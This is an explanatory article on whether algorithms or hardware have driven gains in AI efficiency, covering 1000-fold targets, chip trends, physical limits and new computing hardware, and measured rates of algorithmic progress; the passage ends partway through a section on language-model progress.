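# Algorithmic and hardware progress in AI efficiency, and what they imply for 1000-fold targets

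## The claim, the 1000-fold targets and the units of efficiency

The efficiency of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the amount of useful work it does for a given amount of computation, energy or money. Engineers raise it by building chips that do more arithmetic per unit of energy, and researchers raise it by finding algorithms, training methods and data that let a system reach the same ability with less arithmetic. Researchers disagree about which kind of progress has contributed more. A group of thirty researchers and the US Department of Energy have each set a target of a 1000-fold gain in efficiency, and the best way to spend money on such a target depends on where past gains came from and how much room for improvement remains.

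### Tokens, parameters and operations

Most measurements of AI efficiency concern language models, which are neural networks that predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The network computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, using its parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. In training, developers run the network over a large body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They track progress by the loss, the average negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower loss means better prediction. Loss is a convenient measure because it falls smoothly as training computation grows, although users care more about whether a model answers questions or writes working code. Running the finished model is called inference.

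The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one multiplication or addition. For a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, EleutherAI's *Transformer Math*, a guide from an open research group, gives a rule of thumb for the total in training:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token it processes, which makes 2PD, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes another 4PD. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens thus needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Inference doesn't adjust the parameters, so the same model needs only about 20 billion FLOP per token, and processing 3 trillion tokens for users takes as much compute as training did. Large commercial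 models take far more compute to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

### The claim in "AI+HW 2035"

*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets out a ten-year plan for developing AI and hardware together. It grew out of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. Its thirty authors work at universities such as Illinois, Stanford and UCLA, and at companies including NVIDIA, Google, AMD, IBM and OpenAI. In the chapter on algorithms, they write that algorithmic innovation has brought "step-function efficiency gains that rival or exceed those achieved through hardware scaling alone".

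Their examples are changes in architecture, the structure that determines what a network computes from its inputs. Before 2017 the standard language model was a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Attention, the core of the transformer, lets each position in the sequence draw directly on the others. More recent state-space models return to a fixed-size memory, but chips can compute its updates in parallel during training. Tri Dao, one of the thirty, is also a co-author of Mamba, the best-known state-space model. Chen and colleagues conclude from this history that a 1000-fold gain will require sustained research into which computation is necessary, in addition to making existing computation run faster.

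The passage gives no figures or measurements. "Hardware scaling" could also mean either better chips or simply more of them, and an algorithm that delivers larger gains than better chips may fall well short of the gains from better chips and more chips combined. Past algorithmic jumps, however large, do not by themselves show that new ones are necessary, because new ones would not be needed if chips could supply a factor of 1000 in time. The argument therefore needs a premise about the limits of hardware. Chen and colleagues state one in a table of technologies, where they write that hardware gains alone will not keep up with the growth of models.

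They are more cautious in their chapter on hardware. On whether hardware still drives AI progress or algorithms have overtaken it, they write that "neither alone is sufficient." They argue that new algorithms depend on what chips can do and that faster chips matter only once algorithms use them. Algorithms may still have produced large gains in the past, but this dependence makes the credit harder to assign, and they attribute only about a factor of ten of the 1000-fold gain to algorithms and models.

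### Ability per joule

Chen and colleagues want the field to judge itself by intelligence per joule, meaning useful capability or task performance per unit of energy. (A watt is one joule per second; a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules.) Three quantities determine it:

ability per joule = (ability per operation) × (peak operations per joule) × (utilization)

Ability per operation depends on the model and how its developers trained it. Peak operations per joule is the chip's top speed divided by its power draw. Utilization is the share of that top speed that a real workload achieves. It falls when the chip has to wait for data from memory, and the chip still draws power while it waits.

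The identity follows from arithmetic. A job of N operations on a chip with peak speed F and utilization u lasts N/(uF) seconds. At a power draw of W watts, it consumes NW/(uF) joules, so the chip performs u × F/W operations per joule. On a chip that peaks at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and draws 1,000 watts, the training run of 6 × 10²² FLOP consumes about 42 megawatt-hours at 40% utilization, excluding cooling. At 10%, it consumes 167 megawatt-hours, or somewhat less in practice, because a waiting chip draws less power than a busy one. Chen and colleagues report that deployed systems often run at only 5–20% utilization. Peak speed is an especially poor guide to inference performance. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report by Jason Li that compares inference chips by memory and communication between chips as well as peak speed.

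Ability has no natural unit. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) used accuracy, meaning the share of questions that a model gets right or, for open-ended chat, the share on which a judging model rates its answer at least equal to a stronger model's. They tested models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token, on over a million questions in all, and compared the best pairing of model and local hardware in 2023 (Mixtral-8x7B on an NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000) with the best in 2025 (GPT-OSS-120B on an Apple M4 Max). Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, a factor of 3.1. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold, which they split into a factor of 3.1 from the model and 1.7 from the hardware. Accuracy per joule, which also reflects how long an answer takes, rose about 18-fold, with a factor of 3.1 from the model and 5.9 from the hardware, because newer chips are faster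 and also draw less power. Whether the model or the hardware contributed more therefore depends on the unit.

A success rate also cannot exceed 100%. Starting from 71.3%, a future model could gain at most another factor of 1.4 by answering more questions correctly, and any further gain would have to come from using less energy per answer. For a target as large as 1000-fold, it makes more sense to hold ability fixed and measure the factor by which the energy needed to reach it has fallen.

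Gains within the identity multiply, because each one reduces what remains after the others. If a task needs half the operations and each operation takes half the energy, the task takes a quarter of the energy. Three tenfold gains make a 1000-fold gain, and ten doublings make a 1024-fold gain.

Multiplying gains is less safe for separate improvements within one term. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, changed components of a small language model one at a time and measured how much training compute each change saved. The individual savings multiplied to a 21.7-fold gain over a recurrent network, but the combined changes achieved a 7.9-fold gain, presumably because some of them removed the same waste.

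It is also easy to count one improvement under two terms. For example, chip designers count quantization, which means storing and multiplying numbers with fewer bits, as more operations per joule because low-precision circuits use less energy, while model developers count it as a better algorithm because ordinary networks lose accuracy at low precision unless someone adapts them. Chen and colleagues themselves list low-precision and sparse designs under chip architecture, and quantization and sparse models under algorithms. (A sparse model has many parameters set to zero, which saves energy only if the chip can skip them.) Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured energy savings of 3 to 3.5 times for each step down in precision. Crediting the same threefold saving to both the chip and the algorithm would give a ninefold total, although the actual saving is only threefold.

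### Compute-equivalent gain

For training, the usual way to measure algorithmic progress at fixed ability is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, coined the term and gave a procedure:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and record its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C, with the improvement.
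3. Estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to match it.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

In the toy example, the unimproved method needs five times the compute, so the gain is 5. Both models must make the best use of their compute, because a badly tuned baseline makes any improvement look larger than it is.

Davidson and colleagues developed the measure for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute. The measure also leaves out the compute used for inference. One technique in their survey generates 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and has a second model choose among them. Its gain is above 26, but each answer takes about 200 times as much compute to produce. A model trained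 with 26 times the compute would be only about five times as large, and take about five times as much compute to run, if its developers increased parameters and data in equal proportion. The technique therefore saves training compute but can use far more energy per answer than the larger model.

Gundlach and colleagues generalize the gain from a number to a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f is constant, a small academic model and the largest commercial one benefit equally. If f changes with C, the gain is scale-dependent, and any single figure applies only at a particular level of compute. The two definitions then also give different figures, because Davidson and colleagues fix the compute of the new method, while Gundlach and colleagues fix that of the old one. If the gain grows with scale, Davidson and colleagues' 2023 definition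 gives a larger figure for the same starting compute.

### What the 1000-fold targets count

Chen and colleagues define success as a 1000-fold improvement in the efficiency of AI training and inference within ten years, and say that this can be measured by intelligence per joule. Another list of ten-year goals in the same paper includes a more than 100-fold improvement in "end-to-end energy efficiency", but they do not explain how the two figures relate.

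The Department of Energy's initiative, Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2), covers microelectronics in general, with computing as its initial focus. Its goal, announced on 12 January 2022, was originally worded as a doubling of energy efficiency every two years or faster, and a more than 1000-fold gain for next-generation microelectronics in two decades (Kaarsberg, 2023, *Microelectronics' Energy Efficiency Scaling for 2 Decades (EES2) Pledge and WG*). The department announced the first pledges, from 21 organizations, in September 2022 (Department of Energy, 2022). By 2024, 65 organizations had signed.

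*Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap* (Kaarsberg and Shankar, 2024) explains the origin of the 1000-fold figure. The energy efficiency of chips doubled about every two years until around 2005 and more slowly afterwards. At the old pace, ten doublings would take twenty years and multiply efficiency by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In the roadmap's scenario, gains of this size would return the energy use of computing to a path parallel with the world's total energy consumption.

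The deadline has since moved. In the Department of Energy's *EES2 Pledge Signing Ceremony Program* (2025), a signatory from Idaho National Laboratory still described the goal as 1000 times over the next two decades. The current text, the Department of Energy's *EES2 Pledge*, sets the goals of resuming doubling every two years and reaching 1000-fold by 2040. Doubling every two years reaches 1000-fold by 2040 only if the count starts in 2020, before the initiative existed; starting in 2022 gives about 500-fold. The initiative is still active, with a meeting at Stanford University on 22 September 2026 titled *Energy Efficiency Scaling for 2 Decades (EES2)* and subtitled "Roadmap to the Next 1000X of Compute Efficiency".

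The 1000-fold targets therefore differ in pace. A 1000-fold gain in ten years requires efficiency to double every year. The pace in the EES2 pledge is half that, and would bring a 32-fold gain in ten years. The targets also use different measures of efficiency. Kaarsberg and Shankar use energy per bit, per instruction and per application, and they include software. An algorithm that answers the same question with a tenth of the operations cuts energy per application tenfold but leaves energy per bit and per instruction unchanged. If a model becomes more capable without using more energy, intelligence per joule rises, but none of these three measures improves.

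Neither target fixes a baseline task or model. Chen and colleagues name no task, reference model or starting year, though they call for shared benchmarks and for tracking the energy used per answer. The closest EES2 comes to a baseline is the phrase "over the current status", in Kaarsberg, Ahmed and colleagues' *Energy Efficiency Scaling for 2 Decades (EES2) R&D Roadmap*. The EES2 working groups compare each candidate technology with the state of the art in its own field. In the 2024 draft, a facility to test the efficiency of demanding software such as AI training is only planned.

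Part of a 1000-fold gain could come from the choice of baseline. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that cloud hardware that handles 64 questions at once achieves 11 to 20 times the accuracy per joule of hardware that handles them one at a time. A 1000-fold gain measured from the one-at-a-time case would therefore include more than a factor of ten that requires no new chip or algorithm.

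## What hardware has delivered and how much room is left

Measured by peak speed, AI chips have already achieved one 1000-fold gain. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compared the inference speeds of graphics processing units (GPUs) made by NVIDIA, where he is chief scientist. The K20X of 2012 could perform 3.94 trillion operations per second. The H100, about ten years later, can perform 4,000 trillion. Dally splits the gain into four factors:

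1000 ≈ 16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (smaller transistors) × 2 (sparsity)

Smaller transistors, which drove progress in computing for decades, contributed little to the recent gains in AI hardware. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* contrasts these gains with those of earlier engineers, who could rely on the physics of ever smaller chips.

### Dally's four factors

The K20X figure is for 32-bit numbers and the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers. A circuit multiplies two whole numbers much as we do long multiplication on paper, multiplying every bit of one by every bit of the other and adding up the results. Two 32-bit numbers require 32 × 32 = 1,024 one-bit products, and two 8-bit numbers require 64, a sixteenth as many. Each product needs transistors, which use energy when they switch. Dally's figures, for older 45-nanometre chips, are 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a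 joule) for a 32-bit multiplication and 0.2 for an 8-bit one. The 8-bit circuit also takes up about a twelfth of the area, so more of them fit on a chip. Addition saves less, because an adder's size and energy use grow roughly in proportion to the number of bits, not its square.

The factor of 12.5 comes from doing more work per instruction. Before any arithmetic, a chip has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers it needs. In Dally's figures, this overhead takes about 30 picojoules, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a single 16-bit multiply-add. NVIDIA's V100 introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply two small matrices in response to one instruction. The arithmetic for such an instruction takes 110 picojoules, equivalent to about 70 multiply-adds, but the overhead is still 30, so the energy per multiply-add falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 2. Matrix multiplication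 also uses each number several times, since two 4 × 4 matrices contain 32 numbers but require 64 multiply-adds. The chip becomes faster as well as more efficient because designers can use the saved area and power for more multipliers. This works for neural networks because most of their computation is matrix multiplication.

NVIDIA also moved from a 28-nanometre manufacturing process to a 5-nanometre one, which made the chips about 2.5 times as fast. To switch a transistor, a chip charges or discharges a tiny capacitor, and smaller transistors hold less charge. The wires between them have not improved in the same way. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) found that wire capacitance per unit length stayed about the same in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. (CMOS is the transistor technology of nearly all digital chips.) Process names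 also exaggerate the shrinkage. In a "3-nanometre" process, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart.

The last factor of 2 comes from skipping zeros. If a developer sets two of every four neighbouring parameters to zero, recent NVIDIA chips can skip them and finish in half the time. Few developers do so. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, writes that "no one uses" this feature, and that the H100's real 16-bit speed is therefore 989 trillion operations per second rather than the 1,979 trillion that NVIDIA advertises. For a network without these zeros, Dally's 1000-fold gain is 500-fold.

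### Speed per chip and speed per watt

Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the comparison to the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers. By then, speed per chip had risen 5000-fold in 12 years, but energy efficiency had risen only 1250-fold. Dally raised the factor for number formats to 32 and that for smaller transistors to 3, and added a factor of 2 for die size, the area of silicon in each chip. The full set of factors now multiplies to 4,800.

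The B200 joins two dies, each about as large as manufacturers can make. Doubling the silicon doubles the speed but also roughly doubles the power, so operations per joule stay about the same. Dally's two totals imply that each chip's power draw rose about fourfold over the period. The relevant figure for a target in ability per joule is 1250.

In the same talk, Dally showed a slide that lists hardware factors and then reads "Model efficiency has also improved – overall gain > 1000x". "Overall" more likely means hardware and models together, and Dally gives no separate figure for models. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025) instead reports him as saying that the efficiency of AI software had also risen more than 1000-fold, which would strongly support the claim that algorithms have matched hardware.

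### Slower measures of the same progress

Other researchers have found much slower growth. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) tracks the best chips at a fixed 16-bit format. Epoch AI also tracks 16-bit speed per chip without the gains from tensor cores, and its *Trends in machine learning hardware* covers earlier trends in energy efficiency. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened between 2019 and 2025. They divided each system's peak 16-bit speed by the power the whole site needs, including cooling. For cost, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter since 2023 by their total price.

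| Measure | Growth per year | Gain in ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA speed per chip, any format (Dally) | 103% | about 1,200× |
| NVIDIA speed per watt, any format (Dally) | 81% | about 380× |
| Performance per dollar, adjusted for format (Epoch AI) | 49% | 54× |
| Speed per watt of the best chips, 16-bit (Epoch AI) | 40% | 29× |
| Speed per chip, 16-bit, without tensor cores (Epoch AI) | 36% | 22× |
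| Speed per watt of supercomputers, 16-bit (Pilz and colleagues) | 34% | 19× |
| Speed per watt of machine-learning GPUs, older trend (Epoch AI) | 26% | 10× |

Most of the difference comes from the number format. Dally's comparison starts with 32-bit operations and ends with 4-bit ones, and counts each as one operation. Without the factor of 32 for formats and the factor of 2 for sparsity, his 1250-fold gain in efficiency shrinks to about 20-fold in 12 years, or 28% a year. That is within the range of 25% to 43% that Pilz and colleagues give for supercomputers, so the two sources agree fairly well about the hardware after this adjustment.

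Pilz and colleagues' trend starts too late to include most of the 12.5-fold gain from complex instructions, which chip designers can make only once. The V100, which already had tensor cores, supplied more than 90% of the computing power in their data between 2019 and 2021. They also found that speed per chip in the leading supercomputers grew 60% a year, much faster than speed per watt, because newer chips draw more power. Better cooling and power supply added less than 5% a year to efficiency, since these systems already wasted little.

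Performance per dollar depends on prices as well as engineering. Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits shows no gain. By this measure, NVIDIA's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much, which gives it 37 times the performance per dollar. The improvement was uneven. Average performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives the rate of improvement as 49% a year, with a range of 36% to 66% in the underlying analysis. Computation can get cheaper without using less energy, because electricity costs much less than the chip. Ho and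 colleagues estimated that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023.

All these rates are peak speeds, so they leave out the time chips spend waiting for memory. Memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. According to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*, the H100 can read 3.4 terabytes per second and the GB300 can read 8, about 2.5 times as much. The B200 has the same memory speed as the GB300, but its advertised arithmetic speed is five times the H100's. Halving the bits per parameter also helps with memory, because each parameter then takes half as long to read.

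### How much of low precision is hardware?

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and Dally describes several ways to adapt a network to such coarse rounding. Developers can choose the range of values that minimizes the total error. A narrower range cuts the few largest parameters down to its maximum, but its values are closer together and represent the other parameters more precisely. In a method called VS-Quant, each group of 16 to 64 numbers has its own scale factor, so an unusually large number reduces precision only within its group. Developers can also retrain the network with the rounding in place so that the parameters adjust to it. Another option is to space the values logarithmically, so that neighbouring values differ by a constant ratio. Rounding then changes a number by at most 9%, compared with up to 33% for evenly spaced 4-bit integers.

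NVIDIA tested VS-Quant on a small chip built for transformers. The chip ran BERT, an early language model, using 4-bit numbers with negligible loss of accuracy, and reached 95.6 trillion operations per joule. Dally puts the H100 at 9 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The test chip reached that efficiency at its lowest voltage, where it can only run slowly, and with half of its input values at zero, so a full-sized product would probably gain less. In a related test, the scale factors added less than 1% to the energy used.

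Dally told the National Academies workshop that reducing precision is harder in training than in inference. Sparsity also depends on work by model developers, who must choose which parameters to remove and then retrain the network to recover its accuracy.

In Dally's 2023 breakdown of the 1000-fold gain, number formats and sparsity together contributed a factor of 32, and complex instructions and smaller transistors a factor of 31. About five of the gain's ten doublings were therefore available only to networks that could tolerate lower precision and sparsity. Hardware still deserves some credit for these doublings, because storing a network's parameters in 8 bits saves memory on an old 32-bit chip but doesn't reduce the energy its multipliers use. How to divide the credit is partly a matter of convention, and the choice can shift a comparison of hardware with algorithms by a factor of up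 to 32.

NVIDIA's newest chips continue to mix the two. At the 2026 Hot Chips conference, the company presented Rubin, a GPU with circuits that pick out the tokens that matter most to attention and drop the others. NVIDIA says this makes the later steps of attention about twice as fast. As evidence that it preserves quality, the company showed two nearly identical portraits, which ServeTheHome called "just one handpicked data point".

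### The energy of moving data

Dally told the National Academies workshop that number formats and complex instructions are "largely mined out". By his figures, the 8-bit matrix instruction uses 160 picojoules for arithmetic and 30 for overhead, so removing the overhead would save only about a sixth of the energy. Going from 4 bits to 2 would leave only four possible values for each number. He also expects little from smaller transistors. He estimates that better sparsity, number formats and data movement could yield about another tenfold gain, and expects another 10- to 100-fold from more efficient and specialized models.

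Reducing data movement could save a lot of energy because arithmetic now uses so little. In Dally's figures for 45-nanometre chips, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules. Reading a 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory beside the multiplier, 50 from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip, and 640 from a separate memory chip. Ho and colleagues give more recent values of about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and 5 picojoules per bit for a read from separate memory, so fetching one 16-bit number takes as much energy as more than 500 operations. Chips are therefore efficient only if they use each number many times after fetching it, which is one reason hardware that handles many questions at once uses so much less energy per answer.

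Most of the energy goes into charging wires, so shorter wires save energy. Engineers can shorten them by placing chips closer together or stacking memory on top of the processor (3D stacking). At the workshop, Vivienne Sze of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named manufacturing cost, the share of chips that work, and cooling among the obstacles to these methods. Cooling is a particular problem in a stack because heat from the lower layers has to pass through the upper ones.

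Light can replace electrical signals over longer distances. Sending a bit through a wire takes more energy the longer the wire is, while the energy for an optical link hardly depends on distance. Miloš Popović of Ayar Labs, which develops such links, reported a 20-fold improvement in energy efficiency in the company's experiments with optically connected GPUs. In late 2024, he expected manufacturing to need another two to three years before optical links could have a large effect.

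### Physical limits of conventional chips

Under Landauer's principle, the best-known physical limit on computing, erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Switching a logic gate in a modern chip takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, over 30,000 times as much. This gap overstates how much conventional chips can improve. They cannot come close to Landauer's limit because they need more energy per bit to keep random thermal motion from flipping it, and they lose most of that energy as heat at each switch. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) models memory circuits in detail and similarly finds that erasure takes far more than Landauer's minimum, largely because the circuit stores each bit as charge on a capacitor and has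 to discharge it.

Ho and colleagues estimated a more realistic limit by adding the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches per operation, which they also used as the number of wires. C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire and V is the voltage. They gave each quantity a range. A minimal circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in each operation, so N is at least 30. Control circuits could raise N to 3,000. They used 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules for Q and 0.1 to 0.6 volts for V, compared with about 0.7 volts today.

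They drew values at random from these ranges and got a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, which puts the limit at about 207 times the H100's 16-bit efficiency. Wires account for more of the energy than transistors do.

One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about one chance in six that conventional chips could ever become 1000 times as efficient as the H100 without a change in precision. Even that probability may be too high, because the estimates mainly count wires inside the arithmetic units and leave out the long connections to memory. The limit also depends on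 transistors much smaller than manufacturers plan to make soon. At the optimistic end, transistors are 2.5 nanometres wide, while in the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing of gates falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

Their limit applies to digital chips that keep memory and arithmetic apart and lose the energy of each switching operation as heat. Reversible circuits would recover part of that energy, but engineers have found them very hard to build with ordinary transistors. The limit also doesn't apply to chips that compute inside their memory or with analog signals.

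### Computing in memory and with analog signals

An analog in-memory chip avoids moving parameters by doing the arithmetic where it stores them. Each memory cell holds one parameter as an electrical conductance. When the chip applies a voltage to the cell, the current through it equals the voltage times the conductance, so the cell performs a multiplication. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. A grid of cells can therefore multiply a matrix by a list of numbers in one step.

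Such chips exist, but they hold few parameters. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that TetraMem has completed the design of its MLX300 for manufacture, after its predecessor, the MLX200, passed tests in silicon. The MLX300 can hold up to 64 million 4-bit parameters, so a language model with 10 billion parameters would need more than 150 chips. TetraMem aims for more than 50 to 80 trillion operations per joule. That target is well above the H100's efficiency but no better than what NVIDIA's digital test chip achieved at the same precision. Analog computation does not by itself guarantee an advantage over a digital chip built for the same narrow task.

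Researchers have reported larger gains for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. *ASSERT* (2026) cites an in-memory system called AIG-CIM with more than 100 times the energy efficiency of an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer GPU from 2020. It also notes that analog cells are slightly inaccurate. Because the same inaccuracy is present at every step, the errors can carry through the whole process. The proposed remedy is to adjust how much randomness the model adds at each step, so, as with low precision, the hardware saves energy only if the algorithm is adapted to its errors.

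Light can do some of the computation too. *Photonics takes the energy out of AI*, in Optics & Photonics News, describes a laboratory optical system that Aydogan Ozcan and colleagues have used to generate images. Their proof of concept sends light through open space, and they suggest that a photonic chip could make the system much smaller.

### Thermodynamic chips and oscillators

Digital chips spend energy suppressing random fluctuations. Thermodynamic computers use them as a source of random numbers, which diffusion models need in large quantities. *Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits* (2026) describes circuits of ordinary transistors that run at very low voltage and produce random numbers with a programmable bell-curve distribution.

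The start-up Normal Computing has built CN101, a thermodynamic chip for diffusion models, which produced its first data in August 2025, according to ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026). ARIA, a British government research agency that funds the project, describes the chip as the first step on a roadmap towards a 1000-fold gain in energy efficiency, but reports no measured gain so far. It also says that nobody yet knows how far the approach can scale or whether it will work across different models.

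Some projections are much higher. Stephen Whitelam of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has suggested that thermodynamic hardware could generate images using a ten-billionth of the energy that current tools need. But its proponents still call the technology rudimentary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Thermodynamic computing could slash energy use of AI image generation*. A fair comparison would also have to hold speed and accuracy constant. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) derives general limits on how far such a computer can reduce energy, time and error together, a question theorists had left largely open.

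Unconventional AI, another start-up, wants to compute with oscillators and has a goal of "1000x efficiency in 5 years", according to Krishnamoorthy, in *The next substrate for intelligence*. In June 2026 it released Un-0, an image generator based on a large group of oscillators that influence one another, like metronomes on a shared table. As Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) explains, each oscillator i has a phase θᵢ, its position in the cycle, which changes according to

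dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural frequency and Kᵢⱼ is the strength with which oscillator j pulls on it. Training adjusts the frequencies and strengths until the oscillators settle into patterns that the system can turn into images. A digital computer must calculate the pull between every pair of oscillators at every moment. The currents in a physical circuit would follow the equation without this calculation, which is how the company hopes to save energy.

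Un-0 has so far run only as a simulation on conventional hardware. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* reported when the model was released that the company had not built a physical chip. On 64 × 64 pixel images, Un-0 scored 6.74 on FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, where lower is better. Unconventional AI says this matches leading conventional methods when they were first published, but acknowledges that conventional models still do better for their number of parameters. The company also writes that Un-0 "validates" the greater efficiency of physical hardware. The simulation shows that oscillators can generate recognizable images, but measuring how much energy they need would require a working chip.

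## Measured rates of algorithmic progress, set against hardware

In 2010, before modern AI, a council of scientists that advises the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had raised performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that the council's evidence came from a single kind of problem, which might not be typical.

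They collected 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and traced their improvement through more than 1,100 research papers. A family contains all the methods that solve the same problem exactly, such as sorting a list. They counted a new method as an improvement if the number of steps it needs grows more slowly as the problem gets larger. Bubble sort, for example, takes about n² steps to sort n items, while merge sort takes about n log₂ n. Merge sort therefore needs about a hundredth as many steps for a thousand items, and less than a thirty-millionth as many for a billion.

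Whether algorithms improve faster than hardware depends on the size of the problem. Sherry and Thompson used the growth of processor speed from 1978 to 2017 as their hardware baseline. Only 18% of algorithm families improved faster than that for problems of size one thousand, 30% for size one million and 43% for size one billion. Nearly half of the families hardly improved, while 14% gained more than 1000% a year because researchers replaced methods whose number of steps grew exponentially with problem size. Algorithms also improved in rare, large jumps, whereas hardware improved smoothly.

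The council's example was linear programming, which means finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints, such as the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) discusses a benchmark of 1,892 problems of a harder type, called mixed-integer, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. On fixed hardware, commercial solvers doubled their speed every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of nearly 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from hardware. However, the head of a company that sells such a solver designed the benchmark and had an interest in showing rapid progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a later comparison of solvers from about 2001 to 2020. In that comparison, hardware made both types of problem 20 times faster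 to solve, while better algorithms made mixed-integer problems 50 times faster but ordinary linear programs, the council's example, only 9 times faster.

### Retraining old and new models to the same score

Hernandez and Brown measured progress in neural networks by how much training compute it took to reach a fixed level of performance. Counting steps doesn't work for these networks, because they give approximate answers to problems that have no clear size. They used the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in the field. The version they trained had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

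"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" counts the training compute that later networks, mostly open-source versions, had used when they matched AlexNet's accuracy. This is the number of operations per image, times the number of images, times the number of passes through the collection up to that point. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it took 22 times fewer passes and each pass required half the arithmetic. GoogLeNet, an earlier network, took 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each required 2.6 times as much arithmetic, so it needed only 4.3 times less compute overall.

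A 44-fold gain in seven years means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown compare this with Moore's law, the old trend of transistor counts per chip doubling every two years, which would give an 11-fold gain over the same period.

The method has the advantage of comparing networks directly, but training choices affect the result. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would be 30-fold. For the newer networks, Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule by which training adjustments get smaller. This often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. They did little other tuning.

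Retraining also cannot measure progress beyond what the old system could do. Hernandez and Brown think new capabilities probably make up a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they observed. They found a similar rate of improvement for a harder ImageNet target of 92.9% accuracy, and faster rates in machine translation and in the games Go and Dota.

They counted operations because dollar costs mix several kinds of progress. In a public contest to reach the 92.9% target cheaply, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. That drop reflects better chips, lower cloud prices and higher utilization as well as better algorithms.

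### Fitting a formula to published results

Retraining a decade of large language models would cost far more, so Anson Ho and colleagues used results that others had already published. They collected data on over 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them. Those models date from 2012 to 2023, and each had a measured loss on text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection used to test language models.

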